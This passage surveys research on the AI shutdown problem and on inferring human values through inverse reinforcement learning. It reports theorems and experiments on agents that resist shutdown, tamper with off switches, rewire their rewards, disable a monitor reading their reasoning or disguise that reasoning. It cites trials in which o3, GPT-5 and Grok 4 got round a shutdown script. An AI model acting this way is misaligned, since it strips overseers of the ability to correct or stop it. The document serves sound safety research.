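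Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 until the robot finds a route around the places where the button works. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, which worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off but failed if the robot gained slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts.

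Carey's example does not contradict the off-switch game theorem, which assumes that the robot's model of human values is correct. But people most need a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed, and in those cases the model may be wrong too. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone. Researchers also disagreed about whether a robot should ever overrule a person who is likely to be wrong. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes this as a debate over whether such overruling is a "feature" or a "bug".

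Neither approach settled how to build an agent that accepts shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed corrigibility as an open research direction and proposed experiments with mechanisms other than uncertainty. The uncertainty approach remains in use, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person.

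### Holtman's construction

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman returned to utility indifference and kept the original five requirements. He simulated an agent running a car factory. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People press the button after six steps unless the agent diverts some production into lobbying them to delay. Without a correction, the agent lobbies. With Holtman's correction, it builds petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, and it does not lobby even when doing so would be very effective.

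His correction compares what the agent could achieve under each utility function from the moment the button is pressed, whereas the earlier one made the comparison from before the agent's last action. This removes the reward for building the arm in the coin example. By the time the arm presses the button, the coin has landed tails and normal operation is worth 0, so the compensation is also 0. Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. The agent still has no reason to avoid the arm, and Holtman's simulated agent accepted a favourable gamble that came with an arm.

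Holtman also made the utility function part of the simulated world, where the agent or anyone else might alter it. The correction subtracts the score that an agent with intact shutdown behaviour would achieve. Suppose that deleting its shutdown code would give the agent a score of −1,000 after a press. An intact agent would score 0, so the correction stays at 10 − 0 = 10, and the total after a press is −990. The agent therefore keeps the code. Holtman proved that it has this incentive whenever there is some chance of a press.

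In the case of the heavy machinery, the correction still rises to cancel the disaster, because an intact agent could not stop the machinery either. Holtman's simulated agent was likewise indifferent about whether to build a second assembly line that nobody could stop. He added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs to shut down successfully, and a large penalty for letting the best achievable shutdown result fall below a threshold. The penalty deterred the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol cars. It would not deter the agent from building one that makes only engines, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. For that case, Holtman relied on the plausible assumption that an advanced agent would want to keep control of its subordinates anyway, but the construction does not ensure this.

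Holtman's proof also depends on several conditions, the most important being that the agent can always choose a best action that leaves its utility function unchanged. No design could meet this condition in a world with his "Unstoppable Weasel", which chews through the agent's wiring. His "Bribal Cat" offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes its own correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its utility function, it took about 5,000 cars to bribe the agent, but Holtman warned that too large a penalty would make it devote much of its effort to guarding against unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites.

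Two further conditions are that the rewards and the outside world do not depend on which utility function the agent holds. If the outside world does depend on it, the agent gains by building a device that would sabotage an agent driven purely by the shutdown function. The device never goes off, but it lowers the term that the correction subtracts, which raises the compensation. Holtman discovered this problem when he could not complete his proof without the condition on the outside world. He then found a second design that needs neither condition. Designers must still ensure that pressing or disabling the button lowers the agent's utility, which is the weakness Carey had found.

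Holtman concluded that his work "closes the major open points" of the 2015 paper. He also acknowledged that an agent can meet all six requirements and still lobby people for other reasons.

### Whether the 2015 paper made the problem look too hard

Holtman later complained that the 2015 paper had started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He correctly pointed out that it proves the failure of one approach and that MIRI has no impossibility theorem covering the rest. He also came to think that the approach failed because it used conditional probabilities where it needed counterfactuals. That explains the failure with the coin but not the one with the machinery, since Holtman's own correction uses counterfactuals and he still had to add a penalty.

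In 2025 MIRI again described the problem as unsolved, in online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the material. One commenter on the post had thought of a solution within minutes, then learned that it was Armstrong's utility indifference with a known fix for the coin problem. The commenter believed it "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching an AI from one goal to another without giving it a reason to control the switch.

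In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If he is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10, so he has no reason to interfere with the button. But the commenter notes that Bob would not spend even a second keeping both places within easy reach. The narrow problem therefore leaves out any incentive to stay ready for shutdown, which was the hardest thing to supply in the 2015 paper.

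MIRI's version of the problem includes that incentive. MIRI's researchers want an agent that keeps the switching code even when it can edit itself, and that installs the same button in every robot it builds. They argue that corrigibility conflicts with general problem-solving ability, because a capable system finds ways around obstacles, including a programmer's correction. They report that several workshops of mathematicians produced no really good idea, but concede that people have worked far less on this problem than on string theory.

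Arbital describes a more technical doubt about counterfactual remedies. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that reasons as if nothing had caused the shutdown button to be pressed, so that it has no reason to link the button to bad luck. The suspected problem is that such an agent might give almost no probability to the actual world, where button presses do have causes. According to a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, John Wentworth argues that his own proposal of this type avoids the earlier failures.

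Others in the discussion thought that MIRI was more confident than its evidence justified. One said that adequate support would look like 20 papers that each weaken the assumptions and show how to get around the resulting theorems. Max Harms, who studies agents whose only goal is corrigibility, agreed that corrigibility conflicts with an agent's usual incentives. But he thought that a partly corrigible agent might also tend to become more corrigible, and he did not know which tendency would be stronger.

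*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer to an impossibility theorem. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or rewire its reward to a large constant. This does not contradict Holtman's result, because the agent in the theorem counts the rewired reward as success, whereas Holtman's agent judges the future by its present reward function. The paper proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

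There is little evidence that the 2015 paper deterred researchers. Holtman used its requirements as his specification and narrowed utility indifference to a version that avoids some of the failures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their game as an alternative formulation of the shutdown problem, but they built it on their existing framework for learning human preferences and might have developed it without the paper. MIRI's authors recall having trouble getting grantmakers and journal editors to understand the problem. If outsiders neglected it, that difficulty is a more likely reason than a belief that someone had proved the problem insoluble.

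## Shutdown theorems used to choose what to build, 2023 to 2026

Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that one way of combining two utility functions fails to produce an agent that accepts shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, investigated how much further the difficulty extends by proving three theorems about a wider class of agents. Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to design. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. They can therefore check, for each condition, whether training could produce a useful agent that breaks it and whether breaking it would help.

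### Three theorems

The first theorem concerns a moment when an agent can influence its shutdown button. Suppose that people will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or try to cause one, which raises it to 0.9. Its choice affects nothing else about the future. The theorem says that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one, if six conditions hold:

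- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it predicts will follow.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It does not care if probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

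To see why, call the future without a press U and the future after a press P, and suppose the agent prefers U. U has three versions, because a full history includes whether the agent tampered. An agent that does not care about tampering in itself is indifferent between the versions of U, and likewise between the versions of P. It treats leaving the button alone as a 0.5 chance of U and prevention as a 0.9 chance of U, so it chooses prevention. Transitivity and the condition about shifting probability ensure that the small differences between the versions of U and P do not change this choice. If the agent prefers P, the same reasoning leads it to cause a press.

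An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The second theorem makes that difficult for agents whose preferences are complete, meaning they either prefer one of any two options or are exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and its preferences are transitive and do not depend on what else is available, then it must prefer Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X.

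Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that same long run. It can therefore consider at most one short run equally good as any given long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent about at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

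Tampering usually takes time or resources, which might deter the agent. The third theorem is that a patient agent will sometimes tamper anyway. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and depend only on how well the agent does at each step and when shutdown comes. Suppose an agent prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and idling tomorrow. If it sees no value in an idle day before shutdown, then finding 50 facts and idling for a day is just as good to it as finding 50 and shutting down at once. It will therefore give up all 50 of today's facts to keep running tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

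### The condition Thornley dropped

Breaking most of the conditions is unattractive. An agent that could not look one step ahead would be of little use, and one that did not prefer better chances of better outcomes could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. It might be possible to train an agent with intransitive preferences, but Thornley could not see how that would keep it from tampering with the button. Impatient agents would give up less to tamper with the button but would also get less done. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks the condition that preferences do not depend on the available options, but it has the failures that Soares and colleagues described.

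The most obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubted that trainers could be confident of the result. They can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it could also mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Training might produce a separate aversion to each method the trainers had thought of, rather than a general aversion to tampering. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it had far more to gain than it ever did in training.

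The remaining condition to drop was completeness. Without it, the second theorem no longer implies that a useful agent has preferences about the button, and the first theorem does not apply to an agent without such preferences. Thornley's paper mentions dropping completeness only as work in progress, and concludes from a quick look that no condition is clearly both feasible and helpful to break. But when he posted the theorems online, he wrote that he had used them to identify his own proposed solution. This is unusually direct evidence that a negative result shaped later work, though it depends on his word, since the theorems and the proposal were two halves of one entry to a prize competition.

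### Preferences between runs of the same length

An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds £10 to the salary, but someone with a gap between a career in law and a career in music may still have no preference after the law firm adds £10.

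Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long. It would have no preference between any short run and any long one, so all 36 of those pairings would be gaps.

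POST concerns choices between definite outcomes, but real agents can usually only change the probability of an early shutdown. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. Such an agent never gives up utility to change those probabilities.

Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of being shut down early, with a summary that scores 3 out of 10, and a 35 percent chance of being shut down late, with one that scores 9. It can spend time writing a script to manage its own running time, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25 percent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes the script. An agent that ignores the odds of early and late shutdown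 does not, because the script lowers the score in both cases, from 3 to 1 and from 9 to 7.

### A reward for varied choices

Thornley and his colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. They therefore want an agent that chooses at random how long it runs and then does as well as it can in that time.

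Ordinary rewards give an agent no reason to vary its choice, so it tends to settle on one length. The Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) instead puts the agent through the same situation many times and penalises repetition. On attempt *i*, the reward is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *n* is how many times it has already chosen this one. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

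Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of longer runs, and the power of λ increases the reward for varying the length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a perfect first attempt earns 1. A perfect second attempt earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent cannot alternate between lengths, because every attempt looks the same to it. If it always chooses the same length, it earns about 1.95 over the two attempts. If it chooses by coin toss each time, it earns just over 2 on average.

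### Tests on trained agents

In 2024 Thornley and four colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds, which are small mazes where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Each maze contained a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins efficiently. But they stored what they learned in a table with a separate entry for each situation, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new mazes.

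Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks instead and tested them in mazes they had not seen. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing two lengths equally often). Agents trained with DReST scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two standard learning algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected more of the coins available for the length they chose, 74 percent compared with 67 and 64 percent for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better in the training mazes, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly helps keep agents from fitting those mazes too closely.

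They also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On new kinds of task, the DReST models had neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary fine-tuning. The DReST models also almost always chose the better work for a given shutdown time.

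A harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the legal case, where the model could trade lower scores at both lengths for a better chance of a late shutdown. None of the training prompts involved probabilities. Cullen and colleagues added 300 prompts on which the trade would raise the expected score only slightly. The table shows how often each model made the trade.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
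|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These figures come from an October 2026 revision. The researchers had found that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order of the options, so they repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options, and let the models reason before answering.

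DReST training reduced paying in every model, but on the main test each model still paid about two thirds of the time or more, whereas a fully neutral agent would never pay. The reduction does not seem to come only from random answering, which would pull the rate towards 50 percent but not below it, because Qwen3-14B fell to 44.6 percent on the prompts with a small gain. The DReST models still changed their shutdown time in at least 95 percent of answers when this improved the work without lowering the score at either length. These results are encouraging evidence that the training carries over to new situations, though choosing between options in a prompt is far simpler than running as an agent with access to its own off switch.

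### Whether the gaps would last

Some critics doubt that a capable agent would keep its preferential gaps. Suppose an agent is due to have a short run with five facts. It may swap this for a long run with three, because it has no preference between them, and then swap the long run for a short one with four. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the agent worse off. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with gaps miss improvements in similar cases, and so have reason to commit in advance to choices that fill the gaps. An agent that did so might again care whether its shutdown button is pressed.

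Sami Petersen replied that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid bad sequences of choices, if it follows a rule against ending up with anything worse than an option it could have had. In the example, the agent may make the first swap but must then refuse the second. The rule prevents dominated choices, but it also makes the agent keep a long run with three facts when it could have a short one with four, as if it preferred the long run. Petersen argued that such effects are limited. They still matter for shutdown, because an agent's earlier choices could make it act as though it cared how long it ran.

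POST also does not prevent an agent from building other agents that would help it however long it runs. Its defenders answer that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it was building. These assurances are weaker than the 2015 requirement that an agent have reason to build only agents that obey shutdown commands.

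### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents perform worse. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and gives the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness rating because Cullen and colleagues compare its score with the best possible score for the run length it chose. Adding coins that only a long run can reach makes the loss arbitrarily large.

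Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thornley answers that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense. Outside simple mazes, an agent's actions seldom determine exactly when it will shut down. If every shutdown time remains possible, a neutral agent does good work for however long it has, rather than choosing at random. It still won't give anything up for extra time, so in the legal case it accepts an expected score of 5.1 when it could have had 5.5. Some loss is unavoidable, because the designers want the agent to refuse that trade. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured this loss on realistic tasks.

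Hudson (2026) also argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a neutral agent ignores how likely each length is, so it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. It might therefore prepare to keep running after the command, even though it almost certainly won't.

### What the theorems assume about agents

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that the theorems establish less about this than people suppose, at least for shutdowns that would avert a catastrophe. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes might also object to tampering with the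 button after such a request, which would violate one of the first theorem's conditions.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not prove that agents will have dangerous preferences. But Carey's example of a faulty robot showed that an agent with the wrong values may disregard a request. Thorstad replies that his dog sometimes fails to do what he wants but "will not eat me", and that an agent can likewise be imperfectly aligned and still heed an urgent warning.

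Experiments offer some evidence about current models. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then explained exactly how to comply, the three models they tested stopped resisting.

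Agents that had a settled preference for running, and didn't care how they kept running, should not be so sensitive to a sentence in the prompt. Most of these results look more like models resolving conflicting instructions, which supports Thorstad's point that requests can change what an agent prefers. Experiments by Cullen and colleagues support the second theorem's prediction that useful agents will have preferences about how long they run. Before any fine-tuning, their models gave something up for a better chance of a late shutdown in 80 to 99 percent of answers on the main test. Nobody had asked those models to stop, so the two findings are compatible.

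### Ranked values

Designers can also drop the assumption that an agent freely trades safety for task performance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* defends incomplete preferences and utilities in which no amount of one value can compensate for losing another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, ranks values this way in response to an impossibility theorem that it also proves.

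In the theorem, an agent can shut itself down and receive no further reward, or it can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Suppose genuine rewards never exceed 1 per step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Without rewiring, the agent can get at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Rewiring the reward to 2.1 gives it 21. The agent therefore rewires its reward instead of shutting down, whatever its task is.

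Nayebi's design scores the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between their weights are large enough that no gain on the task can justify acting without approval. For example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with a task score from −1 to 1. An agent that waits keeps the switch available, so even if it does as badly as possible on everything else, its total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without waiting can reach at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

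The design succeeds because it rewards waiting directly and because the scores come from fixed formulas that the agent cannot rewrite. Nayebi accepts that an attacker might overwrite these formulas in practice. Splitting the score into five parts cannot explain how the design avoids the impossibility theorem, because the parts are still added into a single number.

The guarantee also weakens quickly over time when the agent has to learn the scores from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of unsafe behaviour has an upper limit equal to the learning error times a multiplier that grows with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 0.4 as much as the one before, the multiplier is 1 for a single round and more than 6,000 for ten. The proof offers little assurance about long tasks unless the errors are extremely small.

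### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson developed a different approach, first published in October 2025, which modifies almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. The approach lets the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The agent's reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have under the original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting the shutdown or change. The agent considers only this immediate reward, although the predicted value includes long-term effects.

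Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, and there is an even chance that people will ask it to shut down on the way. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests, but this lowers its reward by 1. Under the original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9. After the transformation with a bonus of 0.1, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts any shutdown request.

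This agent violates the condition in Thornley's theorems that it does not care about tampering in itself, because it values actions directly. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and loses no performance before people request one. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that the results of an action do not depend on which goal the agent has. The agent has no reason to avoid blocking requests unless doing so sets back its goal, so designers must make sure that it always does. To ensure that any new agents are corrigible too, designers need to know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

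Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read each model's reasoning and shut it down if it planned to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to almost none. The models still cheated on about 92 percent of tasks, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Since the goal appeared only in the prompt, the experiment measured how well models follow a description of a corrigible goal. Hudson expects that training on such a goal would instil it more robustly, but has not yet tried this with language models.

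## Inferring what people value from what they do, 2015 to 2026

The robot in the off-switch game defers to a person because it expects their choices to reveal what they value. To learn from those choices, it needs a model of how people's values lead to their actions. In December 2017 two researchers published a proof that observing people's behaviour, however closely, cannot by itself provide that model.

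### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy, such as a person's observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they hoped it would help scientists model how people and animals learn, and help engineers build agents that succeed in a particular domain. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does. A driver's many small steering movements, for instance, may all follow from wanting to arrive soon without hitting anything.

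Alignment researchers hoped that inferring human values from behaviour would mean nobody had to write them down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also has far more data available than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it needs no human labels, as Joar Skalse notes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*.

An IRL algorithm relies on a behavioural model, a rule for how a person's actions depend on their reward function. The simplest model assumes that people always act optimally. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for random mistakes. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the action's expected long-term value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 1, a person choosing between actions worth 2 and 1 picks the better one about 73 percent of the time.

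People also make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that wrongly attributes the delay to a preference for immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

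Even a correct model of a person's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what they value. Suppose a person counts each step's reward 0.99 times as much as the one before, and their reward function is changed to add 990 for entering the kitchen, subtract 10 for each further step there, and subtract 1,000 for leaving. If the person leaves after one step, the 1,000 penalty counts as 990 and cancels the reward for entering. The changes cancel over longer visits too, so the person behaves exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a proof that, under a standard model of noisy behaviour, no amount of data can rule out changes of this kind. Observing the person in different environments can reduce the ambiguity.

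### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing the behavioural model. They described a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. The observer has to recover *p* and *R* from the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), alone, but knows that policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

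Suppose someone eats cake whenever it is on the table. They may be rational and like cake. They may dislike cake but be anti-rational, always choosing what they like least. Or they may want nothing at all and eat cake regardless. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so watching the person for longer will never show which is correct. But a machine designed to help them would serve cake under the first explanation, hide it under the second, and have no reason to do either under the third. A friend might suggest a fourth explanation, that the person wants to lose weight but keeps giving in to temptation.

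Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return the policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Shah and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with pointing out the same obstacle in 2015.

Armstrong and Mindermann used a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show how much harm this ignorance could do. That paper is about robots whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the reading in the shower is false or the readings everywhere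 else are.

The bound concerns regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Suppose a machine serves either cake or fruit on each of ten days. One possible reward function gives a point for each day of cake, and another gives a point for each day of fruit. If the machine serves cake on seven days, its regret is 3 under the cake function and 7 under the fruit function. The two regrets add up to 10 however the machine divides the days, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if every reward function and every corruption is possible, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the largest possible regret.

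The researchers did not find this surprising, since they had allowed any relation between true and observed reward. They took it as a reason to state more precisely how the two are related. For example, designers might be able to guarantee that the observed reward is correct when the robot is back in the laboratory.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem for human values. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

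Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour also provide a way to generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann found three degenerate pairs that are hardly more complex than the behaviour:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. This is the person who wants nothing and eats regardless.
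- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Under this explanation, nobody ever makes a mistake.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Under this explanation, everything the person does is a mistake.

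If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe, each of these pairs might take only a few hundred more. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could get around this requirement by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each.

A sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite goal. If planner *p* produces the behaviour from *R*, then a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying *p* produces the same behaviour from −*R*. In this version, the dieter who gives in to temptation wants to gain weight but has a planner that inconsistently pursues the opposite of what they want. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so even if a search for simple explanations found the right one, it would also find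 one that was about as simple and had exactly the wrong goal.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts theories of what a person wants with theories in physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory and general relativity always make the same predictions, so an engineer can safely use either. Two theories of what a person wants may also agree on every prediction, but a machine built to satisfy those wants will act very differently depending on which theory it uses.

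### The limits of the result

The theorem depends on allowing every possible planner. Anyone who assumes that people are roughly rational can reject the anti-rational cake eater. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

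"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) only conjectures that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because it has to specify which actions are mistakes, and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to separate this error from a real taste for good chocolate. People's judgements about which choices are errors vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

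This does not establish the conjecture. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to describe it. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of a record of events, even though they also determine what would have happened under other conditions, which the record does not. If people's brains contain something like wants and plans, the shortest description of their behaviour might contain them too, but the problem of the mirror image would remain. Some programmers write goals as rewards to maximise and others as costs to minimise, and that convention, which is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants, could determine which sign takes fewer symbols.

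NeurIPS accepted the paper and published the reviews of an earlier draft (NeurIPS, 2018). One reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and that the argument about simplicity relied on a strong, unjustified assumption, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. Another reviewer doubted that the paper would have much impact, because researchers already knew that IRL was ambiguous and existing methods still performed well.

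The theorem also covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may call because she wants his money and her cards will probably beat his, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence suggests that she will. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might be able to tell which she wanted, but only if they knew what each part of the algorithm represents.

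Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility that machines could learn human values. They pointed out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. People must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions, so designers have to build them in.

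### Attempts to supply the assumptions

Armstrong himself then set out a research agenda for doing this. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring but people supply the assumptions and definitions. Armstrong proposed starting from comparisons that people make in their own minds, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, and combining them into a single utility function. He cited the theorem as his reason for looking beyond behaviour. This is strong evidence of the theorem's influence, though as its co-author he was especially likely to act on it.

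Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, and used the theorem to decide what they had to assume. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This was not enough, because someone who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. They therefore tested their method with each of two further assumptions: that they knew the true rewards for some of the tasks, or that the person was close to optimal.

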